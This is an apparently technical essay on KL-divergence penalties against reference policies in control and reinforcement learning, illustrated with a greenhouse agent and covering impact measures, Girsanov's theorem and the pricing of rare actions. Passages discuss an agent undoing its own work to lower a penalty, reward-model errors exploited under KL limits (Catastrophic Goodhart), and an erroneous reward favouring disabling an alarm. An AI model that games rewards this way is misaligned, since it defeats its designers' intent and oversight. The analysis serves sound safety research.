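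*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the state the agent has brought about with the state that would have followed from doing nothing. The method calculates how much harder each possible state has become to reach, and the penalty is the average of these losses. It lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. The paper gives the example of an agent making an omelette, which can't avoid breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would prevent the omelette no matter how high the reward. A KL cost on actions with a no-op reference works like such a rule even though it looks like a penalty, and it forbids reversible actions as well.

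*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The default setup uses 30 randomly generated reward functions and compares how much the agent could earn under each after the action and after a no-op. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total the agent could earn after the no-op. In most of the paper's small grid worlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. It can then earn nothing more under any of the 30 functions, so the penalty is exactly 1 and, with the penalty weighted by λ, the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. The agent never finishes when λ is above 1, but finishing is worthwhile at the default of 0.67, even though a policy of doing nothing would never reach the goal.

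All three measures compare against the world, state or set of attainable rewards that inaction would produce. The penalty depends on how much the agent's action changes the result, not on how often an inactive agent would have taken that action. Heating a greenhouse that would have stayed warm anyway could therefore have almost no penalty.

A finite penalty can still stop an agent from acting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a very different world from inaction. The agent then does nothing unless the penalty weight λ is small, which may allow harmful side effects. But reducing λ at least lets the agent act, which wouldn't work if the penalty were a KL cost on actions with a no-op reference.

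### Doing nothing in the middle of a task

"Doing nothing" is ambiguous once an agent has started a task. If the greenhouse agent has already turned on the heater, doing nothing could mean sending no more commands, which leaves the heater running. It could also mean switching everything off, or returning the greenhouse to the condition it would have been in without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. This settles the question only if we know how the equipment behaves without its controller. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is an AI that never ran. This differs from the no-op because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the mere presence of an AI can affect the world.

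*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the problems with two baselines, one in which the agent never acted and one in which it stops acting now. The first gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The second baseline avoids that incentive, but stopping in the middle of a task can be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

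With an impact measure, a bad baseline gives some actions the wrong penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent can still steer, but it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. With a KL cost on actions and a deterministic no-op reference, steering has an infinite cost, so the only policy with a finite cost is to do nothing and crash.

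A safer baseline would prevent the crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest one that follows the road, and Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, though both groups acknowledge that such baselines are hard to design. But if the new baseline is also deterministic, any deviation still has an infinite KL cost, so the agent has to copy the baseline exactly. The car would stay on the road, but it couldn't brake for an obstacle unless the baseline already did.

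## What happens as the reference's noise shrinks to zero

Any deviation from a deterministic reference has infinite KL cost, but the cost can be finite if the reference is noisy. We can see how the two cases are connected by starting with a noisy reference and shrinking its noise to zero.

Let x be the temperature of the greenhouse, and suppose it follows

dx = a(x) dt + u dt + σ dω.

Over a short time dt, the temperature changes by the sum of three terms. The drift a(x) is the average effect of the weather. The control u is the push from the heater, in degrees per hour, which the agent can adjust as it watches the temperature. The last term is noise, where σ sets the size and ω is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval of length h is normally distributed with mean zero and variance h, independent of everything before it. The reference is the same equation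 with u = 0. Control theorists use u for both the push and the controlled dynamics, because the push determines the next-state probabilities.

### Girsanov's theorem

Over a short step of length h, the next temperature under the reference is normally distributed with mean x + a·h and variance σ²h. The heater raises the mean by u·h but doesn't change the variance, so the agent can only shift this distribution, as Todorov points out.

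Girsanov's theorem compares random processes that have the same noise and different drifts. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, derive it by relabelling the noise. Suppose the heater is on and the noise contributes Δω during one step. For the temperature to change by the same amount with the heater off, the noise would have to contribute Δω + uh/σ. A normal distribution with variance h has a density proportional to exp(−(Δω)²/2h), so the log of the ratio between the two probabilities is

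[ (Δω + uh/σ)² − (Δω)² ] / 2h = u·Δω/σ + u²h/(2σ²).

A path is a long sequence of such steps. Probabilities multiply along it, so the log-ratios add, and as h shrinks the sum becomes

(1/σ) ∫ u dω + (1/(2σ²)) ∫ u² dt.

The KL cost is the average of this quantity under the agent's own behaviour. The agent sets the push before the next bit of noise arrives, and the noise has mean zero, so the first integral averages to zero. With several controls, |u| is the length of the push, and the cost is

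KL(u‖p) = E_u ∫ |u|²/(2σ²) dt.

Heating at 2 degrees per hour for one hour therefore has a KL cost of 2 nats if σ = 1. This number measures how unlikely the noise alone would have been to produce the same warming.

The derivation assumes that the control is not too large. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, impose a condition that excludes controls that would inject infinite energy in a finite time. *Representation formula for the entropy and functional inequalities* (2010) uses a weaker condition. It proves that if the expected value of ∫|u|² dt is finite, the controlled paths are absolutely continuous with respect to Brownian motion with σ = 1, and the KL cost is at most half that value. *Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition* (2011) assumes from the start that the KL divergence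 is finite, which simplifies the proofs.

The cost can be lower than half the energy when the push depends on something that an observer cannot tell from the temperature. For example, if a hidden coin toss determines whether the agent heats or cools, an observer who sees only the temperature has to guess the result. The KL cost of the temperature path is then lower by up to log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

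Blumenthal and colleagues work out the force that makes a randomly moving particle arrive exactly at a point y at a fixed time. The force is (y − x) divided by the time left, where x is the particle's current position. It grows without limit near the deadline, and the total KL cost is infinite. The KL cost becomes finite if the particle only has to arrive within some tolerance of y. For example, with σ = 1 and no drift, the KL cost of ending an hour within 0.1 degrees of the starting temperature is at least 2.53 nats, and for 0.01 degrees it is at least 4.83 nats.

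Reducing the noise itself has an even higher KL cost. If the agent could make the random part of each step 10% smaller, the KL cost would be 0.0104 nats per step, however short the step. With one-second steps, that comes to 37 nats an hour, and the hourly total grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

### Pushing where there is no noise

The KL cost of a given push rises as the noise falls. Pushing the temperature by two degrees per hour for an hour has a KL cost of 200 nats at σ = 0.1 and 20,000 nats at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0 the reference temperature follows a single path, and any push moves the temperature off that path, so the KL cost is infinite, as it is with the no-op reference.

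Noise in one quantity doesn't reduce the KL cost of pushing another. If the greenhouse also has a humidifier, and the humidity follows a fixed course when left alone, any push from the humidifier has an infinite KL cost, however noisy the temperature is.

With several variables, the equation becomes

dx = a(x) dt + B u dt + C dω,

where the matrix B describes how the controls move each variable and C describes how the noise does. Girsanov's argument disguises the push as a shift in the noise, so it needs a shift γ with Cγ = Bu. The KL cost is then ½ E_u ∫|γ|² dt, using the smallest such γ. If no γ works, the cost is infinite. For every push to have a chance of a finite cost, the noise must be able to move the system in every direction that the controls can.

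In the supplement, Todorov states a stronger condition,

CCᵀ = B R⁻¹ Bᵀ,

where ½uᵀRu is the cost of the control per unit of time. This is the condition for the continuous version of the Bellman equation to become linear. Minimising over u leaves a term that is quadratic in the slope of the cost-to-go. Substituting z = exp(−v) produces a second quadratic term, this time from the noise, and the two cancel exactly when the condition holds. The noise and the controls must then act in the same directions, and a control must cost more where the noise is weaker.

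*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) derives the same condition with a cost weight, CCᵀ = λBR⁻¹Bᵀ, and concludes that no control can act in directions without noise. Some λ always satisfies the condition when there is one variable and one control, but with more, the condition restricts which costs a designer can choose. For example, if the temperature noise has size 1 and the humidity noise has size 0.1, the cost per squared unit of control must be 100 times as high for humidity as for temperature, regardless of how much electricity the two machines use. This makes the KL cost hard to interpret as effort.

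A variable needs no noise of its own if the controls affect it only through another variable. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2008), Kappen gives the example of an object pushed by a force. The force changes the velocity directly and the position only through the velocity, so the matching noise acts directly only on the velocity. The freeway car in the previous section has the same structure, so its infinite cost comes from the finite time step.

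Papers from 2026 state the condition in slightly different ways. Kataoka and colleagues require the controls and the noise to span the same directions, and *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) requires them to share the same state dimensions. Villanueva (2026), in *Path integral control in the complex plane*, requires only that B = CG for some matrix G, which lets the noise also act where the controls can't. That is enough for Girsanov's argument, but the best path distribution may then need a shift in the noise that no control can produce. If so, the agent can't reach the optimum given by the linear equation.

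### Letting the cost weight shrink with the noise

The agent pays λ times the KL cost, or

(λ/(2σ²)) · E_u ∫ |u|² dt.

The weighted KL cost, (λ/2σ²)·E_u ∫|u|² dt, grows without limit as σ falls only if λ stays fixed or shrinks more slowly than σ². If λ = Rσ² for some constant R, σ cancels and the expression becomes (R/2)·E_u ∫|u|² dt, an ordinary quadratic control cost.

One of Kappen's examples shows the effect on behaviour. Suppose the temperature has no drift, x is its distance from a target, and the agent incurs a penalty of ½αx² at a deadline. With T hours left, the best push is −αx/(R + αT), where R = λ/σ². The table is for a greenhouse that is 5 degrees too cold with an hour left and α = 1.

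| σ | KL cost of 2 degrees per hour for an hour | Best push if λ = 1 | Best push if λ = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

If λ is fixed, the agent stops heating as the noise shrinks to zero, but if λ is proportional to σ², it closes half the gap on average at every noise level.

The best push doesn't depend on σ here because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. In other problems it does, even with R fixed. In Kappen's example, a spider can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. It takes the bridge when sober, but when drunk it might fall off, so its best route is around the lake. As σ goes to zero, the agent's paths concentrate around the lowest-cost one, and Kappen recovers the equations of Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard method for control without noise.

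Blumenthal and colleagues describe the limit for whole distributions. If many greenhouses have temperatures spread around 18 degrees, the lowest KL cost of spreading them in the same way around 20 an hour later goes to infinity as the noise vanishes. But 2σ² times that cost approaches the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared temperature change under the most efficient rearrangement and equals 4 here.

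The quadratic cost is a limit of KL costs, but no KL cost against the noiseless reference reproduces it. At σ = 0 the formula gives zero times infinity, so the constant R must depend on how the noise shrinks to zero. Suppose the temperature noise has size σ and the humidity noise has size σ². If λ = σ², then as σ shrinks to zero, the cost of temperature control stays finite while the cost of humidity control goes to infinity. The limiting reference is the same as if both noises had shrunk at the same rate, but the agent can no longer use the humidifier.

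*Stochastic Quantization as Optimal Control* (Wang, 2026) keeps λ fixed and adjusts the objective instead. Wang trains neural networks to steer a random process so that it has a chosen distribution at a deadline. The cost at the deadline is lower for endpoints that the reference seldom reaches, which in theory offsets the KL cost of reaching them at any noise level. In practice, the trained controller reproduced every peak of a one-dimensional test distribution at a noise amplitude of 0.5, but failed to resolve the secondary peaks at 0.1.

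### A flat fee in discrete problems

The discrete version of this limit replaces the small noise with a small probability ε of doing anything but wait. Suppose the reference gives action a the probability ε·w(a), where the shares w(a) add up to 1. Set λ = c/log(1/ε) for some constant c. The charge for taking a with certainty is then

λ·log( 1/(ε·w(a)) ) = c + c·log(1/w(a))/log(1/ε).

The second term goes to zero with ε, as long as w(a) is positive. An agent that deviates with probability δ incurs a penalty of about c·δ, because the other parts of its KL cost stay bounded while λ goes to zero. In the limit, each deviating step adds a fixed penalty of c.

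Say that opening a vent makes up 99% of the reference's deviations and disabling the alarm makes up 1%, and let c = 3.

| ε | λ | Charge for opening a vent | Charge for disabling the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.65 | 3.01 | 6.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.013 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

Shutting the gas valve, which this reference never does, has an infinite charge in every row.

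The agent can now weigh benefits against the fee. On the hot afternoon, when opening a vent is worth 5 units, it opens one with probability 0.96 at ε = 10⁻² and almost always at ε = 10⁻⁶. An action worth less than 3 units would become rarer as ε shrinks and disappear in the limit.

Shrinking the noise to zero also removes the information about which deviations are normal. Suppose an error in the reward function makes disabling the alarm worth 6 units. At ε = 10⁻², the agent is still 21 times as likely to open a vent as to disable the alarm. The two are about equally likely at 10⁻⁶, and at 10⁻¹² the agent is about 100 times as likely to disable the alarm. In the limit, the agent takes whichever permitted action has the highest reward, as long as that reward exceeds the reward for waiting by more than c. The reversed divergence in the previous section had the same weakness.

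A fixed cost per deviation also doesn't measure how large the deviation is or how long it lasts. Turning the heater to full costs the same as turning it up slightly. Heating for an hour costs 3 units if one command keeps the heater on, but 180 if the agent has to repeat the command every minute. The quadratic cost avoids both problems because it is close to zero for small pushes and its integral doesn't depend on the length of the time step.

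The two limits are nonetheless closely related. The chance that noise of size σ carries the temperature d degrees away within an hour is very roughly exp(−d²/(2σ²)). If we call this chance ε, then log(1/ε) is d²/(2σ²), so c/log(1/ε) is proportional to σ². The quadratic cost still distinguishes large movements from small ones because large movements become improbable much faster as the noise shrinks. A discrete reference can also distinguish between actions if their probabilities shrink at different rates. For example, an action with probability ε² has a limiting fee of 2c. The designer would have to choose those rates, since the final reference, which always waits, does not determine them.

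If λ falls faster than 1/log(1/ε), the KL penalty goes to zero, and if it falls more slowly, the penalty goes to infinity. Raising the state costs while keeping the reference fixed, as in Todorov's shortest-path method, has the same effect as lowering λ alone. The only remaining constraint is that the agent cannot make transitions that have zero probability under the reference.

### Random inputs as the reference

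Under Girsanov's theorem, an agent can follow a fixed rule such as "heat at 2 degrees per hour" at a finite KL cost, because the system's noise keeps the temperature random. In a system without its own noise, all the randomness has to come from the agent. Ito and Kashima study such systems in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022).

Ito and Kashima begin with a problem in Todorov's discrete-time framework, which lets the agent choose any next-state probabilities that the reference allows. A real controller can't do this when the states are continuous and noise enters together with the control, because it can't make the next state less variable than the noise makes it. They prove that, for a standard class of such systems, a controller could carry out the framework's optimal policy if it saw each step's noise before choosing its input. It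 could then cancel the noise, which no real controller can do.

Their solution changes the reference. The next state is x' = f(x, u), with no added noise, and the reference is the same system with random inputs w in place of the agent's. In the greenhouse, the reference is a heater set at random instead of one that nobody touches. If each input leads to a different next state, the optimal policy has the same form as Todorov's, but over inputs instead of next states, and the equation for exp(−v) stays linear.

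Under the new reference, a policy can use any input in the range of the random ones, but it can't be deterministic. As Ito and Kashima observe, a deterministic policy has an infinite KL cost against a continuous reference, like the heater setting of exactly 20 degrees earlier, so the optimal policy has to be random. Even a policy of never heating has an infinite cost, because an input of exactly zero also has probability zero.

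The KL cost grows slowly as the agent acts more precisely than the reference. If the reference input is normal and the agent keeps the same mean with a tenth of the standard deviation, the KL cost is 1.81 nats per step. At a hundredth of the standard deviation it is 4.11, and each further factor of ten adds about 2.30. The KL cost of shifting the mean grows much faster as the reference narrows, because it depends on the square of the shift divided by the reference's variance. This term causes the very large penalties when a learned reference's variance collapses.

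For linear systems with quadratic state costs and normal inputs, Ito and Kashima find that the optimal policy is the linear-quadratic regulator, the textbook controller, plus normal noise. One of their examples has the dynamics x' = 0.85x + 0.1u and a reference input with variance 1.5. Well before the end of the run, their formulas give an average input of −0.95x with a standard deviation of 1.15, slightly below the reference's 1.22. Cutting the reference variance by a factor of 100 shrinks the average input to −0.014x, so the agent barely reacts to the state.

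Multiplying the state costs by 100 at the same time, which is equivalent to dividing λ by 100, restores the average input of −0.95x and leaves a standard deviation of 0.115. Ito and Kashima plot two cases related in this way, which have the same average control, but one is less random. Repeating the change brings the policy closer and closer to the ordinary regulator, even though the exact regulator has an infinite cost at every stage.

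With a finite list of inputs, a deterministic policy can have a finite KL cost. Ito and Kashima balance a simulated pendulum on a cart by choosing among 21 horizontal forces between −20 and 20 newtons, with a reference that draws them from a discretised normal distribution with σ = 5. The KL cost would be 9.84 nats per step for always pushing with 20 newtons and 1.84 for never pushing. The optimal policy is still random. It keeps the pendulum upright, but its varying force keeps the cart and pole shaking.

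## What an action costs when the reference rarely takes it

Always pushing the pendulum's cart with 20 newtons cost 9.84 nats per step because the reference chose that force only about once in 19,000 steps. The same rule holds in any discrete problem. If the agent always takes action a, then u(a) = 1 and every other term of the KL cost is zero, which leaves

KL(u‖p) = 1·log(1/p(a)) = −log p(a).

This is the price of the action. Under the greenhouse's logged reference, the prices are:

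| Action | Reference probability | Price in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Open a vent | 0.0299 | 3.51 |
| Call the gardener | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Shut the gas valve | 0 | ∞ |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | ∞ |

The earlier controller opened a vent 299 times as often as it called the gardener, but the KL cost of calling is less than three times that of opening a vent. Each tenfold drop in an action's probability adds 2.30 nats, so even a one-in-a-trillion action has a KL cost of only 27.6 nats.

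The KL cost of a policy u is the average of −log p(a) over the agent's actions minus the policy's entropy. Here p(a) is the probability of action a under the reference, and the entropy, H(u) = −Σ u(a)·log u(a), measures how random the policy is. Dvijotham and Todorov use this identity to show that a KL cost is an ordinary cost on actions plus a reward for randomness. On the hot afternoon with λ = 1, the agent opened a vent 82% of the time. The average of −log p(a) was 2.89 nats and the entropy was 0.47 nats, so the KL cost was 2.42 nats.

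### The reward needed to offset a price

How much better must a rare action be before the agent takes it half the time? Dividing the formula for π(a) by the one for π(b) cancels the normalising sum, so

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = log( p(a)/p(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/λ.

If a has reference probability p and b is the only alternative, the two are equally likely when

r(a) − r(b) = λ·log( (1−p)/p ).

The same formula works for several alternatives if they all have the same reward.

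| Reference probability p | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 11.0 |
| 0.0299 (open a vent) | 1.74 | 3.48 | 17.4 |
| 0.0001 (call the gardener) | 4.61 | 9.21 | 46.1 |
| 0.000001 | 6.91 | 13.8 | 69.1 |

Opening a vent on the hot afternoon was worth 5 units, which is above break-even at λ = 1 and far below it at λ = 5. The probability of taking an action rises gradually with its value. With λ = 1, the agent calls the gardener 10% of the time when the call is worth 7.0 units more than the alternatives and 90% of the time when it is worth 11.4 more. The width of this range is proportional to λ.

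*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests the break-even condition on a toy problem with two good answers. One has a reward of 0.75 and a KL cost of 4.05 nats, and the other has a reward of 1 and a KL cost of 5.95 nats. The formula predicts that the preference flips at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the experiment, the trained policy favored the more common answer at λ = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at λ = 0.10.

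Whether the penalty on a rare answer matters in practice therefore depends on λ. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value for language models. At that weight, an advantage of only 0.014 offsets the penalty on a one-in-a-million answer, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by more than 10⁴³.

### Habits and exceptions

The price is the cost of taking an action every time. If the agent takes it with probability δ and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities, the KL cost is

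δ·log(δ/p) + (1−δ)·log( (1−δ)/(1−p) ),

which is close to δ·( log(δ/p) − 1 ) when δ is small but well above p. For an action with p = 0.000001:

| How often the agent takes it | KL cost per step | KL cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Half the time | 6.21 | 12.4 |
| 1 step in 10 | 1.06 | 10.6 |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.082 | 8.2 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 3.6 |
| 1 step in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

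Most of the saving comes from using the action less often, but the KL cost per use also falls. Raising the action's probability δ slightly above the reference's adds almost no cost, but the marginal cost rises without limit as δ approaches 1. So if the alternatives also have positive reference probability and the rewards are finite, the agent never takes the action with certainty, even though doing so would have a finite cost.

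The low figure for one step in 100 assumes that the agent picks those steps at random. Suppose instead that the gas leaks in 1% of steps, that the reference calls the gardener with probability 0.000001 whether or not there is a leak, and that the agent calls only when there is a leak, and always then. The average KL cost is then 0.138 nats per step, because each call adds the full 13.8 nats, just as it would if the agent called at every step. During a leak, calling still has to be worth about 13.8λ more than waiting before the agent calls half the time.

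An action the reference rarely takes can still be worthwhile if a single use brings a large benefit. Suppose opening a vent at every one of 100 steps would bring 0.5 units each time, for a total of 50. At λ = 1, opening it every time would have a KL cost of 351 nats, and the agent's best policy only raises the rate of opening from 3% to 4.8%. A single call to the gardener worth 50 units has a KL cost of 9.21 nats, and the agent almost always makes it. A KL cost therefore suppresses repeated actions with small benefits much more than rare interventions with large ones.

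The large benefit may also be an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained on a learned reward that sometimes overrates an output. It proves that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL cost arbitrarily close to zero. To increase the average by roughly c, the policy raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t. The KL cost is at most c/t times log(1/p), where p is the chance of such a reward under the reference. Because log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, the KL cost shrinks to zero as t grows.

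Suppose the reference has a 1/t² chance of getting a reward above t, for t ≥ 1. Its average reward is then 2. An agent that always got a reward above a million would have a KL divergence from the reference of at least 27.6 nats. An agent that gets one once in 100,000 tries can have a divergence of just 0.00015 nats per try, yet these rewards add at least 10 to its average. If they come from errors in the reward function, the increase has no real value.

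The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The highest-reward input their search found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference model. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Habits remain expensive however cleverly the agent arranges the rest of its behaviour. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) derives the inequality

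KL ≥ δ·log(1/p) − log 2

for an event with probability p under one distribution and δ under the other. The paper applies it to measures of shared information, but the proof works for any pair of distributions. It merges all outcomes into "the event happened" and "it didn't", which can't increase the divergence, and then drops a term that is never negative. For a one-in-a-million action taken half the time, the bound is 6.21 nats, the same as the exact cost to two decimals. For one use in 100 the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out a cost of zero.

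Only a reference probability of zero rules an action out completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that with a full-support reference, the optimal policy cannot collapse to a deterministic one. This is true only in the strict sense. Full support also allows the odds of 10⁴³ to 1 that GX-Chen and colleagues calculate, and at those odds no one would ever see the less likely answer.

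### Adding up the steps of an episode

As with the temperature paths in the previous section, the log-ratios of the steps add up over an episode. Averaging them under the agent's behaviour gives the chain rule,

KL(whole episode) = E_u Σ KL( u(·|x_t) ‖ p(·|x_t) ),

where x_t is the state at step t. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, use this to treat control as a choice among distributions over whole trajectories.

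One certain use of a one-in-a-million action therefore costs 13.8 nats, and 100 uses in a row cost 1,382, assuming the reference decides afresh at each step. The agent's freedom over timing also matters:

| Use in an episode of 100 steps | KL cost of the episode |
|---|---|
| Each step with probability 1/100 | 8.2 |
| Exactly once, at a random step | 9.2 |
| Once, at a step fixed in advance | 13.8 |
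| At every step | 1,382 |

Choosing the step at random lowers the cost by log 100, or 4.6 nats, because the reference has 100 chances to take the action. Having several ways to succeed lowers the cost for the same reason. In one of Kappen and colleagues' examples, an agent has eight steps to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The optimal controller is equally likely to move the first block left or right. Committing to one direction would add at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, without improving the result.

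The chain rule uses the reference's probabilities given the current state, so a long unusual sequence can add little to the KL cost after its first step. If the earlier controller seldom called the gardener but always stayed on the line once it had called, making the call adds 9.21 nats and staying on the line adds nothing.

Discounting limits the total KL cost of repeating an action forever. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) analyses a model that multiplies both the reward and the KL cost at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, calling the gardener at every step has a total KL cost of 9.21/(1−γ), or 921 nats, the same as 100 undiscounted calls. Since rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1 per step, one action can be worth at most 100 units more than another. At λ = 10, the agent will therefore never take an action more than half the time in a state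 where the action's reference probability is below about 0.000045.

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same sum applies. There are too many possible texts to calculate the average exactly, so training programs estimate it by sampling texts and adding up a term for each token, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators*. If a program adds the sampled log-ratios directly to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), their gradient averages to zero. The penalty then does not systematically push the model towards the reference, however large the log-ratios are. Subtracting the log-ratios from the reward instead gives the correct gradient on average.

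*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) relies on the KL cost accumulating over tokens. It trains a language model to agree with the majority of its own answers, which the model might achieve through degenerate reasoning. The paper proves that if degeneration changes a constant fraction of the reasoning tokens, and each changed token adds at least c to the KL cost, the total grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. It concludes that degenerate reasoning becomes unfavourable, but this also depends on λ. With λ = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the penalty for changing 1,000 tokens is only 0.1 units of reward, so a reward of 1 for agreement would easily outweigh it.

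### Todorov's bound and shortest paths

The largest finite KL cost of one step is the bound given earlier, −log of the smallest nonzero reference probability. Todorov uses this bound to find shortest paths in a network. The reference is a random walk that takes each of the d links from a node with probability 1/d, so choosing a particular link has a KL cost of log d. Each step outside the goal also has a state cost ρ.

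Let s be the length of the shortest path and D the largest number of links from any node. Following the shortest path costs ρ·s plus at most s·log D in prices. No policy can reach the goal in fewer than s steps, because links that don't exist have zero reference probability, and the KL cost is never negative. The cost-to-go v therefore satisfies

ρ·s ≤ v ≤ ρ·s + s·log D.

Dividing by ρ shows that v/ρ lies between s and s + s·log D/ρ, so it approaches s as ρ grows. Once s·log D is below ρ, rounding v/ρ down gives s exactly. In a small grid world, Todorov found that the values of v/ρ at ρ = 50 rounded down to the correct lengths. The values at ρ = 1 were too large but nearly proportional to those at ρ = 50.

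On the map of internet routers, the shortest paths had up to 15 steps and ρ was 40. The average router had 6.4 links, so 15 steps at that average would add 27.8 nats of KL cost, less than the state cost of one extra step. This is only a rough check because some routers have many more links, but every error Todorov measured at that setting was between 0 and 1.

If ρ is too large, the algorithm can produce false zeros. It calculates exp(−v), which for a 15-step path is about exp(−600) at ρ = 40 and below exp(−1050) at ρ = 70. Double-precision arithmetic rounds anything much below exp(−745) to zero. Todorov tried ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, with 500 sets of destinations for each, and found that a middle range gave neither wrong path lengths nor false zeros.

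The limit would still hold if the random walk rarely took some link on the shortest path. A link with probability 0.000001 would add 13.8 nats to the KL cost, about a third of one step's state cost at ρ = 40. That share shrinks toward zero as ρ grows. If the probability were zero, the method would instead find the shortest path that avoids the link.

### The same price for help and harm

The KL cost of an action depends only on its reference probability. If the earlier controller had disabled the alarm once in 10,000 steps, disabling it would have a KL cost of 9.21 nats, the same as calling the gardener. The reward has to account for any difference in how good or bad the two actions are.

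Two options with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference at every λ, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. If calling the gardener cooled the greenhouse just as well as opening a vent, the agent would still open a vent 299 times as often as it called. For the two to be equally likely, the reward for calling would have to be 5.70λ higher.

A designer who chooses the reference can make each action's cost reflect the harm it does. Dvijotham and Todorov convert a list of action costs ℓ(a) into a reference by setting p(a) proportional to exp(−ℓ(a)). The KL cost of each action is then ℓ(a) plus a constant. For disabling the alarm to cost 10 nats more than opening a vent, the reference must disable the alarm 22,026 times less often than it opens the vent. A log of past behaviour has such ratios only if the earlier controller happened to avoid actions in proportion to the harm they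 do.

Another option is to adjust the reward to offset an action's low probability under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues choose one good answer as an anchor, usually the most common one, and set a reward threshold. Every answer above the threshold then gets the anchor's reward plus λ times the difference between the anchor's log-probability under the reference and its own. In the greenhouse, with opening a vent as the anchor, calling the gardener would get the extra 5.70λ and become as likely as opening a vent. This works only if the reward function is right about which actions are good. If an error put disabling the alarm above the threshold, it would get the same adjustment. No finite adjustment is enough for the gas valve.

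## How useful new actions come to be excluded

A reference usually comes from past behaviour, such as the greenhouse log, or from a default, such as waiting. Either way, an action that nobody has used gets little or no probability. The penalty for choosing it, −log p(a), doesn't depend on what the action achieves. So the agent uses a new action routinely only if it beats the alternatives by more than about λ times this penalty, and it never uses an action whose reference probability is zero.

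The earlier greenhouse controller never shut the gas valve, so the agent never shuts it during a leak, however much damage the gas does. A small positive probability might not be enough to change that. If the controller had shut the valve once in a million steps, the KL penalty for shutting it would be 13.8 nats. With λ = 1 and a benefit of 10 units, the agent would shut the valve in only 2% of the steps during a leak. On the hot afternoon, the same agent opened a vent 82% of the time for half the benefit. It would shut the valve almost always if the benefit were 20 units.

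This reasoning assumes that the reference gives the new action a low probability, which depends on how the designer describes actions and situations.

### New plans made of familiar steps

A plan can be new even if all its steps are familiar. Suppose the agent responds to a leak by opening a vent at two successive steps to clear the gas and then calling the gardener, a sequence the earlier controller never performed. If the designer adds the whole plan to the list of actions as a single "clear the gas" command, that command will have a reference probability of zero because it isn't in the log. The designer could instead leave the list unchanged and apply the KL cost to each step.

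| How the reference treats the plan | Price in nats |
|---|---|
| One command that never appears in the log | ∞ |
| Three steps, each independent of the one before | 3.51 + 3.51 + 9.21 = 16.2 |
| Three steps, with a 90% chance that one vent opening follows another | 3.51 + 0.11 + 9.21 = 12.8 |

The agent does the same thing in the greenhouse in every row of the table, but the KL cost differs because the table uses three references. The chain rule gives an episode the same KL cost however we divide it into steps, but only if the reference stays the same. A reference estimated from the frequencies of whole plans gives zero probability to every plan missing from the log. A reference over steps includes an assumption about how steps combine, so it gives some probability to combinations that have never occurred.

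Dividing an action into smaller steps can also increase its KL divergence from the reference. Suppose a motor closes the valve in 40 small turns, and at each one the reference is equally likely to continue or stop. Closing the valve then has a KL divergence of 40·log 2, or 27.7 nats. With a single "close" command that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step under the reference, the divergence is only 6.91 nats.

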